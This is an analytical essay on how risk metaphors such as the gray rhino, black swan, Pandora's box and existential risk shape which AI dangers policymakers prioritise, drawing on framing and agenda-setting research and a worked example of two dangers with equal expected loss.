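# How Risk Metaphors Affect Which AI Dangers Policymakers Prioritize

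## Metaphors, frames and the policy agenda

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, the Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang warned that disorderly competition between countries over AI would become a "gray rhino", a large, obvious danger that people neglect. He also called for rules made with the United Nations at the centre, so that AI would prove to be "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a "Pandora's box", according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025).

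Risk metaphors describe a danger by way of something else, such as an animal or a mythical box. Two other descriptions are common in debates about AI. Some writers speak of black swans, which are unforeseen events with large effects, and others of existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The choice of description could matter for policy. A government that expects surprises has reason to build up reserves and response teams, while one that sees a particular danger coming has reason to deal with it now. Whether the words affect officials in this way is an empirical question, and the researchers who study it come from fields that use "metaphor", "frame" and "narrative" in different and overlapping ways.

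### Metaphor, analogy, frame and narrative

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, research fellow Matthijs Maas catalogues 55 ways of describing AI. In the textbook distinction, a metaphor implies that two unlike things have something in common, while an analogy is a comparison from which someone draws a prediction or an explanation. Maas mostly sets this distinction aside because cognitive science suggests that people process the two in similar ways. He defines both as describing an AI issue in terms of a different phenomenon, technology or historical event, on the assumption that the two are comparable in some way that matters for judging or responding to the issue.

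That definition is broad enough to cover both "Pandora's box" and a whole monograph on AI and the atomic bomb. The older distinction between metaphor and analogy is still useful for weighing evidence, because an analogy has parts that a reader can check. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can teach us that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. With the "gray rhino" metaphor, an official can check only whether the danger is probable, visible and neglected.

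A frame is broader than a metaphor. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the definition that most later work cites. To frame an issue is to select certain aspects of it and make them "more salient" in a text, to promote a particular view of the problem. A speaker can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, judge it morally and recommend a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Journalists who used it presented a civil war abroad as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral issue and American support for the other side as the solution.

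A text can frame an issue without a figure of speech. Entman cites an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 people would die under it.

Ding's answer at Davos shows how a metaphor and a frame can overlap without being the same. The rhino metaphor presents the problem as a neglected danger and implies a judgement on whoever neglects it. Ding gave the cause (disorderly competition) and the remedy (rules centred on the UN) in the ordinary sentences around it. If his answer persuaded a delegate, the metaphor may have had little to do with it. An experimenter can test the metaphor by swapping one word, but a large effect from swapping the whole paragraph is evidence about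 the frame and doesn't show that the metaphor had an effect.

A narrative adds actors whose actions have consequences over time. Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* also uses the word for public metaphors and expert mental models, but its main example is a narrative in the strict sense. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, and two months later China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into starting a space programme. American journalists, and then a commission set up by Congress, adopted the Cold War comparison. Boine argues that this story made export controls feel natural and cooperation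 on AI safety seem naive.

The timing is consistent with the Go match prompting China's plan, but China might well have published it anyway. As Boine also notes, many governments were publishing AI strategies at the time, and Canada's came out in March 2017, before Ke Jie's match.

### A literal claim among the metaphors

"Existential risk" differs from the other terms in this group because it is literal. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and executives, that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) quotes the statement. The signatories claimed that a particular outcome is possible, so readers can ask how probable it is.

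Existential risk still belongs in the comparison because the category also works as a frame. The signatories picked one of AI's many possible consequences and placed it beside nuclear war, which brings to mind the kind of institution that deals with nuclear war. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) treats existential risk as one of three rival "imaginaries", or shared pictures of the future. The other two are accelerationism, whose supporters want faster development, and critical AI scholarship. The study compares texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute, and examines how each picture shapes policy recommendations. A set this small can show that writers who start from different pictures recommend different policies, but not which of them any government listened to.

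The effect of a statement's wording is hard to separate from the effect of its literal claim. A minister who funds safety research after reading the 2023 statement may have responded to the claim or to the names underneath it, and might have done the same if the signatories had written "the end of the human race". To isolate the effect of the wording, a researcher has to express the same claim in different words. The animal metaphors raise the same problem to a lesser degree, because anyone who calls something a gray rhino is also claiming that it is probable.

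### How an issue reaches the agenda

Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues gain the attention of the public, the media or government while others do not. Herbert Simon pointed out that a person consciously attends to only one or a few matters at a time, and Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) apply the same limit to governments in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. Small communities of specialists in agencies, legislative committees and interest groups handle most issues most of the time. These communities can handle thousands of issues in parallel, each changing slowly because few outsiders are watching. Congress and the president, however, take up high-profile matters one or a few at a time. A committee that holds a hearing on AI therefore has less time for other issues, such as pensions.

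The limit also applies within an issue. Decision-makers facing a complicated choice tend to focus on one main attribute. If a policy promotes economic growth but harms human rights, their preference can reverse when their attention moves from the growth to the harm, even though their values haven't changed. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that a metaphor could matter, because a new description can draw attention to a different attribute without adding any facts.

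The most popular account of how issues get through comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who in a 1984 book described three "streams" of activity that run through government more or less independently. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, describes them plainly:

- Problems: the conditions that officials have come to see as something they should deal with.
- Policies: the proposals that analysts and experts develop, often for years, whether or not anyone is asking for them.
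- Politics: elections, public mood and the pressure of interest groups.

An issue gets onto the agenda when the three come together during a brief "policy window", which a crisis or a change of government may open. A focusing event, a sudden event such as an accident that draws attention to a problem, can open one but doesn't always. Signé cites research by Thomas Birkland, who found that the effect depends on the policy area. It matters whether the public already takes an interest, whether the causes are clear and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

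The people who join the streams are policy entrepreneurs, who invest time, energy and resources in getting a change made. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that they do this by linking the solution they prefer to a problem already under discussion. The solution may well come first. An advocate of licences for AI developers can wait for an accident and then present licensing as what would have prevented it. A metaphor is useful at that moment because it suggests whether the accident could have been foreseen. Calling it a gray rhino implies that officials ignored a warning, while calling it a black swan implies that nobody could have known.

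Kingdon's model better explains why issues reach the agenda than why policy on most of them stays the same. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones addressed the second problem with their theory of punctuated equilibrium, which describes long periods of stability broken by bursts of change. In their theory, a policy image is the common understanding of an issue, "a mixture of empirical information and emotive appeals". A venue is an institution with the authority to decide, such as a congressional committee, a court or a state government. Policy changes slowly under a policy monopoly, in which one set of institutions controls an issue and a single favourable image supports that control.

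Civilian nuclear power in the United States was a policy monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. Opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage, and the monopoly began to collapse. A new image can bring in new participants, and those who lose in one venue can try another.

The pattern appears in budgets too. Baumgartner, Jones and their co-authors plotted the annual percentage changes in 60 categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2003. They found a great many tiny changes, few moderate ones and more very large ones than in a bell curve, which is the shape the changes would form if governments adjusted smoothly to circumstances.

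### Four links from wording to money

The claim that a metaphor changes policy is really four claims in a row:

1. Wording changes how people understand a danger.
2. That understanding changes what officials attend to.
3. Attention changes what governments decide.
4. Decisions move money and staff.

The natural way to test whether wording affects understanding is an experiment in which people are randomly assigned to read the same facts in different words. Showing that a metaphor appears in speeches is not enough. Entman warned that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on the audience's thinking, because people bring their own ideas to what they read.

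In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. Respondents who read that a president had justified a foreign policy with a historical analogy were, on average, 7.4 percentage points more likely to think the president had chosen the best strategy than respondents who saw no analogy. But analogies did no better than other reasoned justifications, such as the advice of experts. Some of the increase may therefore come from giving a decent reason, and the comparison itself may add little.

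A survey of the public cannot establish whether a change in how officials understand AI affects how much attention they give it. An official can come to see AI as a gray rhino and still be too busy to give it more attention. Testing this link requires records of what officials spend time on, such as hearings, bills, speeches and meetings, before and after a new description comes into use. It also requires a comparison with something the new description did not affect, because attention to AI has risen for many reasons at once.

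To connect attention with decisions, researchers have to follow issues from hearings to adopted laws or rules, and count the many that never get that far. Signé describes a model in which getting a proposal onto the agenda and getting it adopted are separate steps, and adoption depends on vetoes and party numbers. Baumgartner and colleagues likewise regard access to the agenda as necessary but not sufficient for major change.

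A policy decision does not guarantee funding. Boine mentions an American law that authorises up to $2 billion a year in military grants for Taiwan from 2023 to 2027, but Congress has to appropriate the funds separately. Evidence for this last link, between decisions and resources, comes from budgets and staff numbers, preferably actual spending and hires.

Evidence for one link between metaphor and policy is therefore weak evidence for the next. In a hypothetical legislature of 100, a metaphor might change how 10 members see a danger, lead 3 of those 10 to spend more time on it, and change the vote of 1 of those 3. An experiment could correctly detect the first effect even though the bill's outcome would most likely be the same. Multiplying these proportions can also understate a metaphor's effect. During a burst of policy change, modest events reinforce one another, and a small push that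 would have no effect in an ordinary year may lead to a new statute.

One also cannot infer what caused a policy change from the spending that followed. American crime policy in the late 1960s had every step in the chain. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Even with data on all of this, Baumgartner and colleagues say it is impossible to tell which of the three trends was the primary cause.

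### Maas's five stages

Maas identifies five stages, from the invention of a technology to its treatment in court, at which metaphors can have an effect.

| Stage | What a metaphor can affect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Which ideas attract engineers and investors | The phrase "computer on wheels" helped sustain support for electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1 |
| Study of impacts | Which disciplines take an interest, and with what methods | The likeness between software code and legal text drew in legal scholars |
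| Regulatory agenda | Whether policymakers take up the issue at all | Emphasis on gruesome injuries boosted campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines |
| Policymaking process | Which problems and policy tools seem relevant | Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms influenced early debates on nanotechnology |
| Legislation and courts | How lawmakers and judges fit a technology into existing law | If judges liken a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may escape liability for what it writes |

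The five stages only partly match the four links. The regulatory agenda concerns attention, and the next two stages concern decisions, but innovation happens largely in companies and laboratories, before any official is involved. None of the stages is specifically about public budgets. The example closest to budgets is "cyberspace". The American military described the internet as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and Maas connects that description with a larger military role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command, which involved money and staff.

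The five stages are more useful for showing where metaphors might affect policy than as evidence that they do. Maas often reports what other scholars have argued, and in most of the cases a metaphor and an outcome simply occurred together. Maas deserves credit for including a case that does not fit. Campaigns against lasers and mines emphasized gruesome injuries, and bans followed, but the same emphasis did less for the campaign against "killer robots". This suggests that vivid framing was not enough by itself to produce the earlier bans.

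### Metaphors chosen after the fact

*Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, which summarizes Maas's work in The Regulatory Review, describes the Cyber Command case slightly differently, saying that the talk of cyberspace "helped justify" the military's role. A metaphor can justify a decision without causing it. Officials may already hold a priority and then pick a metaphor that suits it, in which case the two would appear together in speeches even though the metaphor did nothing to produce the priority.

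Research on foreign policy, a neighbouring field, provides direct evidence for this. Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, studied how members of Congress used two analogies in the Persian Gulf crisis of 1991: Munich, as a warning against appeasing a dictator, and Vietnam, as a warning against entering an endless war. They concluded that members mostly used the analogies to justify choices already determined by ideology and party. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, gives an older example from the Suez crisis of 1956. The British prime minister Anthony Eden wrote to President Eisenhower comparing Nasser's seizure of the canal with Hitler's moves in the 1930s, to win American support for military action.

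Other scholars think analogies affect how officials reason. *The Dialogue over War and Peace in the United States* reports the view of the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong that arguments from history perform cognitive functions that matter for policy decisions. Private conversations are the place to look for evidence of this. Mumford retells Bob Woodward's account of a National Security Council meeting on the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, where President Bush was frustrated that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War, "the wrong analogy", and had Vietnam in mind instead. Bush seems to have been using the analogy to reason, but he also wanted to prepare the American public for a long war, so even in private it is hard to separate reasoning from persuasion.

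The objection also concerns only the speaker. Even if an official picks a metaphor purely for effect, it may still help win a vote or a budget if the audience responds, as Blair and colleagues' respondents did to presidential analogies. Policy entrepreneurs presumably choose their words with that in mind. But because of the objection, the fact that ministers who speak of gray rhinos fund work on visible dangers would not be enough to show that the metaphor led them to do so.

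Researchers have a few ways around the problem. Experiments can assign metaphors at random, so that people's earlier priorities don't determine which one they hear. Archival researchers can check whether a metaphor appears in private papers from before the decision. Researchers who have only speeches can still compare officials of the same party and ideology who use different metaphors, and check the order of events. That order counts against Ding's rhino metaphor as a cause of China's AI regulation, because Ding said in the same answer at Davos that China already had robust systems for regulating AI.

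## What the four framings say about a danger

Each of the four framings suggests a remedy because it carries assumptions about how probable a danger is, whether people can see it coming and whether they can undo the damage. Politicians use the terms loosely, but the writers who coined or popularised them defined them more strictly. The Institute for Law & AI catalogue lists the "algorithmic black swan" and existential risk under the heading of AI's impact, but does not include gray rhinos or Pandora's box.

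### Black swans

Nassim Nicholas Taleb's 2007 book *The Black Swan* defines a black swan as an event that meets three conditions. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people make up explanations that make it look predictable. The name comes from a bird that Europeans spoke of as impossible until Dutch sailors saw some in Western Australia in 1697. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt 2024) quotes Taleb's three conditions at the start of an argument about AI regulation.

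Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Taleb's example is a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Every meal adds to the turkey's evidence that humans are kind, so its confidence is highest just before the slaughter. The butcher expects the slaughter, so it is a black swan only for the turkey. Likewise, the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for most Americans but not for the people who planned them. Black swans can also be beneficial, and Taleb counts the rise of the internet as one.

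Taleb holds that nobody can usefully compute the probability of such an event, mainly because there is too little data. If a disaster has a true chance of 0.1% a year, a country with a century of good records still has about a 90% chance of finding no case in them, which is also what it would find if the disaster were impossible. Analysts therefore fit a curve to the ordinary years and use its tail to estimate the chance of extreme cases, where small errors in the curve cause large errors in the estimate. If the true spread of a bell curve is 10% wider than the analyst thinks, an event two standard deviations from the average is about 1.5 times as likely as calculated, but an event five standard deviations out is almost ten times as likely. The analyst may also have picked the wrong curve. Large swings in financial markets, for example, happen far more often than a bell curve implies.

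If estimates of the odds are worthless, trying to forecast the event is a poor use of money. Taleb instead recommends robustness, which means limiting the damage from any shock without having to predict what it will be. A government can do this with spare hospital beds, low debt, backup systems and many small institutions instead of one that is too big to fail.

*Black Swans*, an entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, disputes the claim about probabilities. Anyone who acts on the plausibility of an event is behaving as if it had some probability, even if they never write the number down. A government that pays 1 billion dollars a year to remove a threat that would cost 3,000 billion is acting as if the chance were at least 1 in 3,000 a year. That is correct, but Taleb can accept it with little change to his position, because the government has to judge only that the chance is above 1 in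 3,000, which is much easier than knowing what it is.

Kolt applies the term to AI, arguing that its dangers are hard to predict because its progress is. In one experiment, a model went from failing at logic and maths questions to near-perfect accuracy just because researchers trained it for longer. Developers also find only the abilities they test for, so a dangerous one can go unnoticed. Kolt's examples of the resulting "algorithmic black swans" include farm-management systems that cause large-scale crop failures and attackers who exploit a flaw in the AI systems that run aviation infrastructure.

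Kolt proposes five principles of "algorithmic preparedness". Regulators should aim to anticipate large-scale harm. They should hold a portfolio of uncorrelated strategies so that one failure doesn't cause others, with several regulators or competing private auditors instead of a single agency. Their methods should scale, since human overseers cannot keep up with fast automated systems. They should also experiment. For example, a government could reward people who find flaws in high-risk systems, then plant some flaws to see whether anyone catches them. Finally, regulators should give worst cases more weight in cost-benefit analysis.

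The last principle draws on maximin, a rule the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sums up as "choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome". Sunstein thinks it is a bad rule for most public policy but a useful one where nobody can assign probabilities, which is the condition Taleb describes. The portfolio principle is close to Taleb's own advice, but the aim of anticipating harm is not, because Taleb starts from the premise that anticipation fails.

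The main objection is that a danger someone has named in advance is no longer a black swan. Kolt's examples are open to this objection. One is a drug-discovery tool that people could use to design chemical weapons, but scientists had already tried this and published the result in 2022. Their system designed the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons in under six hours. Kolt also gives Covid-19 as an example of a black swan, but acknowledges in a footnote that Taleb objected to the label. Taleb called it a white swan because experts were sure that a global pandemic would come at some point. Writers use "grey swan" for the cases in between, extreme events that are very unlikely but conceivable. Most of the AI disasters described in policy papers are grey swans by this standard.

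One reply is that naming a type of event is different from foreseeing the event. A regulator who knows that AI could cause an accident in infrastructure still doesn't know which system will fail, or when, or how. A grey swan to a safety researcher may also be a black swan to a cabinet that has never heard of it, and Taleb himself wants people to "turn the Black Swans white" by finding out where they are vulnerable. These points are a fair defence of general preparedness but a weaker defence of the black swan label, because once people can describe a danger in some detail they can also prepare specific protection against it. A government worried about AI-designed nerve agents, for example, can start checking who orders the ingredients.

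### Gray rhinos

A gray rhino is a highly probable, high-impact threat that people neglect despite ample warning, unlike Taleb's black swan, which comes without warning. Policy analyst Michele Wucker introduced the idea at Davos in 2013 and developed it in a 2016 book, *The Gray Rhino*.

A gray rhino is therefore visible by definition, but not everyone has to neglect it. In *Gray rhinos and risk awareness in China and the U.S*, the journalist Jeremy Goldkorn asked Wucker what a gray rhino was. She complained that Western reporters use the term only for things that everybody ignores, which English already calls the elephant in the room. A gray rhino is something that "only some people neglect", and the others gain a large advantage. Some people see the animal charging and act, some get trampled, and some step aside and let it trample somebody else.

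In the book, Wucker describes five stages in how people respond to a threat. They first deny the problem, then muddle, admitting it but finding reasons to put it off. Next they diagnose it and argue over what to do. They panic when the threat is almost upon them, and finally, with luck, they act, though sometimes too late. Knowing the stage helps an official choose a remedy, because each stage has different obstacles. Evidence may help a ministry in denial, but one that is muddling already has the evidence and probably needs a deadline, a budget line and somebody whose job depends on the outcome. Since panic is a bad time to design a policy, it makes sense to agree beforehand on the plan and what will trigger it.

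When Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos about disorderly competition over AI, he used Wucker's term "gray rhino", which Chinese officials had applied to financial risks for years. The competition is visible, but people dispute how probable a disaster from it is and how large it would be, so it meets Wucker's conditions less clearly than duller problems do. A better fit is the flood of wrong answers that reached Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The answers looked reliable but were often mistaken, and there were too many to check one by one. Kolt recounts that the site banned them. The harm was probable, visible and already under way, though the site's moderators did not neglect it.

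It is easy to call a danger obvious after it has happened. Many warnings come before a crisis, and most come to nothing, but afterwards people remember the one that came true. Taleb's third condition for a black swan describes this habit, so a real black swan will tend to be retold as a gray rhino. The best defence is to hold people who use the term "gray rhino" to warnings that somebody wrote down beforehand. Wucker does name her rhinos in advance. Asked for the biggest threats to the global economy, she listed financial fragility, climate change and inequality. But threats this broad are almost bound to produce some bad event that seems to confirm the warning. Wucker also acknowledges that gray rhinos look different from every perspective, which leaves an official with many of them and no way to rank them.

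It is also unclear whether people neglect a danger because they fail to look or because they have no reason to care. Wucker's image of the person who lets somebody else get trampled suggests the second. Kolt makes a similar point about AI developers, who face pressure to outpace their competitors and would not bear most of the harm to society from an accident. A developer in that position can already see the danger, so more warnings will not change its behaviour much, but making it liable for the damage might.

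Wucker points out that a risk changes once people perceive it and act on it. This makes successes hard to count. If a regulator deals with a gray rhino in time, the harm doesn't occur, and a sceptic can argue that it never would have.

### Pandora's box

The Greek poet Hesiod told the story in the eighth or seventh century BC. Prometheus steals fire for humans, and Zeus takes revenge by sending Pandora, the first woman, with a jar full of evils. She opens it, the evils escape, and only hope stays inside. The scholar Erasmus turned the jar into a box in a sixteenth-century translation. In a German essay, Klinke and Renn, two scholars of risk, retell how Prometheus foresees the consequences and turns Pandora away. His brother Epimetheus, whose name means something like "afterthought", takes her in.

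In the Pandora myth, the danger depends on one irreversible act. There is no risk until the box is opened, and then the harm is certain and permanent. The danger is also known in advance, since Prometheus knew about it. Comparing a technology to Pandora's box therefore implies that the decision to release it matters far more than anything regulators do later.

*Communicating Climate Change*, a 2009 article by the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet, includes this way of talking among eight frames that recur in debates about science. Nisbet labels it "Pandora's box/Frankenstein's monster/runaway science"; the other frames include social progress, economic development, and public accountability. People who use the runaway frame either call for precaution against possible catastrophe or express fatalism, believing that the consequences can no longer be avoided. Nisbet was building on the work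 of the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who found a "runaway" theme in American commentary on nuclear power. Its tone was one of resignation that people had not understood what they were getting into and now had to live with it.

So the frame leads to opposite policies depending on whether the speaker thinks the box is still shut. A speaker who thinks it is shut will favour a ban, a moratorium or a licence that developers need before release, while one who thinks it is open will see little left to do except adapt. Researchers who have tested the frame on the public had to choose one version, and their results may not apply to the other.

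In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies used the precautionary version in an open letter to the United Nations about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. "Once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close," they wrote. The warning could also apply to AI models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot get them back.

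In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an academic version of the idea without the myth, a dilemma that Kolt treats as central to regulating AI. Early in the life of a technology, nobody can predict its social consequences. By the time they become clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that controlling it is slow, difficult and expensive. Collingridge's account differs from the myth in two ways that matter for policy. Control gets harder gradually instead of vanishing in an instant, and nobody can foresee the consequences at the start, whereas Prometheus knew what was coming.

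History supports Collingridge's gradual picture. Armies opened the box when they used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, yet states later agreed to destroy their chemical weapons. In 2023 the United States eliminated the last of the stockpiles that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. States also agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. A defender of the Pandora framing could reply that inspectors can count gas shells, whereas copying a model file leaves no trace. That seems right, so the framing suits published software better than the weapons for which the founders used it.

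Another objection is that keeping Pandora's box shut also keeps in the benefits. Kolt rejects the strict precautionary principle, which puts safety above everything else, because it ignores what society loses by not using a technology and because regulation can also backfire. Some pandemic lockdowns, for instance, did harm by cutting people off from health care. Sunstein offers a more moderate rule that still takes irreversibility into account. When regulators face a loss they could not undo, and are unsure when or whether it will come, they should be willing to accept some extra burden to keep their options open. On that view, irreversibility might justify a year's delay for more testing but not a permanent ban.

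### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard meaning in a 2002 paper, which defines it as a risk where an adverse outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly, as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

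Both definitions cover more than extinction. Ord includes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a lasting dystopia, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. A pandemic that killed half of all people would not qualify under either definition if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The harm must be irreversible, as with Pandora's box, but its probability can be one in two or one in a billion, and people may be watching the risk closely or have no idea that it exists.

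Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He puts the risk from AI that is not aligned with human values at 1 in 10, the largest from any single source, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He says any of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI would mean anything from about 3% to 30%.

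The case for putting such risks first rests on the size of the loss. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's people and a war that kills everybody. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second also prevents every later generation from existing. Bostrom estimated the size of this loss in a 2013 paper. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, with lives of about a century each, there is room for 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. His proposed rule of thumb was to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

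The remedy has to be preventive, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Bostrom adds that safety from extinction is a global public good. Most of the benefit goes to people in other countries and people not yet born, so national governments will tend to spend too little on it. This reasoning supports international agreements and publicly funded research. For AI, it supports work on keeping advanced systems under human control, and perhaps limits on building them.

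Critics raise two objections to this multiplication. The stakes are so large that almost any probability, however tiny, can outweigh every ordinary concern of government, which many philosophers take as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. The calculation also counts people who would never exist if the catastrophe happened, and not everyone accepts that failing to create them is a loss comparable to a death. Ord's figures allow a reply that avoids both problems. If a programme reduced the risk from AI from his estimate of 10% to 9.9%, it would save an expected 8 million of the 8 billion people alive today, without counting anyone in the future.

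But this reply depends entirely on the 10% figure. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no set of similar past events to count and no accepted theory from which to derive a number, so they rely on their own judgement. Taleb's complaint is similar, and the LessWrong reply, that a government doing nothing about AI extinction is also acting on an estimate, a low one, applies here too. Ord's figure is therefore roughly an informed guess. It is enough to justify some spending on prevention, but not to settle how much or to show that AI should come ahead of better-measured dangers.

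### Six classes with Greek names

In its 1998 annual report, *World in Transition*, the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) used myths to sort risks and matched each myth with a policy. The council thought that multiplying damage by probability was too crude for global environmental risks, so it added other criteria: how uncertain the estimates are, how widely the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether people can reverse it, how long it takes to appear, whether those who benefit are also those at risk, and how much public conflict the risk provokes.

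Each class groups risks that are extreme in the same way (Klinke and Renn, 2006, *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*).

| Class | What the risks have in common | Examples | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very low probability, very large damage | Nuclear power, dams, large chemical plants | Science-based |
| Cyclops | Large and fairly well-known damage, uncertain probability | Earthquakes, floods, new infectious diseases | Science-based, with some precaution |
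| Pythia | Uncertain probability and uncertain damage | Sudden shifts in the climate, some genetic engineering | Precautionary |
| Pandora's box | Wide, lasting and irreversible damage that people often discover only after the cause has spread | Certain human interventions in the environment | Precautionary |
| Cassandra | High probability and high damage, but a long delay | Climate change, loss of species | Discursive |
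| Medusa | Great public fear, low risk according to most experts | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

A "discursive" strategy uses public discussion to build awareness and trust. The goal in every class is to reduce the risk to a level that ordinary regulation can handle, though not necessarily to zero.

The other three framings each resemble a class in the table. The gray rhino corresponds to Cassandra, the prophetess whom the Trojans did not believe. The black swan is closest to Pythia, the oracle whose prophecies were always ambiguous, though the council could list examples of Pythia risks and nobody can list true black swans. Existential risk has no class of its own but best fits Cyclops, because the size of the loss is clear and its probability is not. Someone who thinks that warnings about AI extinction are hype would choose Medusa, but the fit is awkward because that class covers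 risks that worry experts less than the public, and many of the people giving the warnings are AI scientists.

The scheme also shows that a metaphor does not always determine the remedy. Wucker wants people to act on a gray rhino. For a Cassandra risk, the council mainly recommends raising awareness, reasoning that people ignore the risk because the damage arrives so late. Both responses are sensible, and neither image gives a reason to prefer one over the other.

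Klinke and Renn write that the names were more than illustration. They say the myths come from a period when the Greeks were moving from subsistence farming and hunting to organised agriculture, and began to see the future as something people make. Still, the council scored and grouped the risks before naming the groups. The strategies follow from the scores, so an official who replaced "Cassandra" with "class five" would get the same advice. It is unclear whether the official would remember it as well or be as likely to act on it.

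### Two dangers with the same expected loss

An invented example makes it easier to compare the framings. Danger A has a 30% chance each year of causing a loss of 10 billion dollars. Danger B has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a loss of 3,000 billion. The expected loss is the probability times the damage:

- Danger A: 0.30 × 10 billion = 3 billion a year
- Danger B: 0.001 × 3,000 billion = 3 billion a year

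An official who looked only at expected loss would have no reason to prefer one to the other. But the two feel quite different in office, because over a five-year term A has an 83% chance of happening at least once and B has a chance of about 0.5%.

Someone who thinks in terms of gray rhinos funds A first, because it is probable and large and anyone can see it coming. The natural response is a prevention programme with a named agency, a budget and a deadline, which is worth up to 3 billion a year if it removes the danger completely. But if a competent agency is already dealing with A, the danger isn't neglected and so isn't a gray rhino.

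The black swan framing favours B, although strictly neither danger qualifies, since both come with stated odds. A reader of Taleb would distrust the 0.1% because thirty years of records would most likely contain no cases of B, whereas they would contain about nine of A, enough for a rough estimate. If the true chance of B were 0.5%, its expected loss would be 15 billion a year. Maximin also favours B, because its worst case, a loss of 3,000 billion, is larger than A's. A cash reserve would not help much, because a government that saved 3 billion a year would need 1,000 years to cover that loss. Backup systems, spare capacity and limits on how much of the economy depends on any one thing would work better, and they also protect against disasters that nobody has thought of.

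An official who sees AI as Pandora's box also needs to know whether each danger is reversible, which the figures don't show. Suppose that B would come from a technology that nobody could recall after release, and that people could repair the damage from A within a year. The official would then put B first, and would require a licence before release or impose a moratorium on it. This would cost the treasury little, though it might cost the developers and their customers a lot. If A were the irreversible danger instead, the official would fund work on A.

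Neither danger is an existential risk as described. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so B would destroy less than 3% of one year's production, comparable to the fall in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. But if B also had a 1 in 100 chance of causing human extinction if it happened, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 100,000 a year, or 80,000 expected deaths a year among people now alive. B would then rank far above A on almost any valuation of a life, and the money would go to research on how B could escalate and to an international agreement to prevent it.

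| Framing | Funds first | Deciding feature | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray rhino | A | Probable, visible and neglected | Prevention programme with a deadline |
| Black swan | B | Odds that nobody can trust, and the worst case | Backups, spare capacity, limits on exposure |
| Pandora's box | B, if its damage is the irreversible one | Irreversibility | Licence or moratorium before release |
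| Existential risk | Neither, or B if it could lead to extinction | Permanent loss of humanity's future | Research and international agreement |

Three of the framings can lead to B, but each involves a different part of government. A civil-protection agency would buy the backups, a regulator would issue the licence and a foreign ministry would negotiate the agreement. A study that recorded only whether officials "prioritised catastrophic risk" would count all three as the same result.

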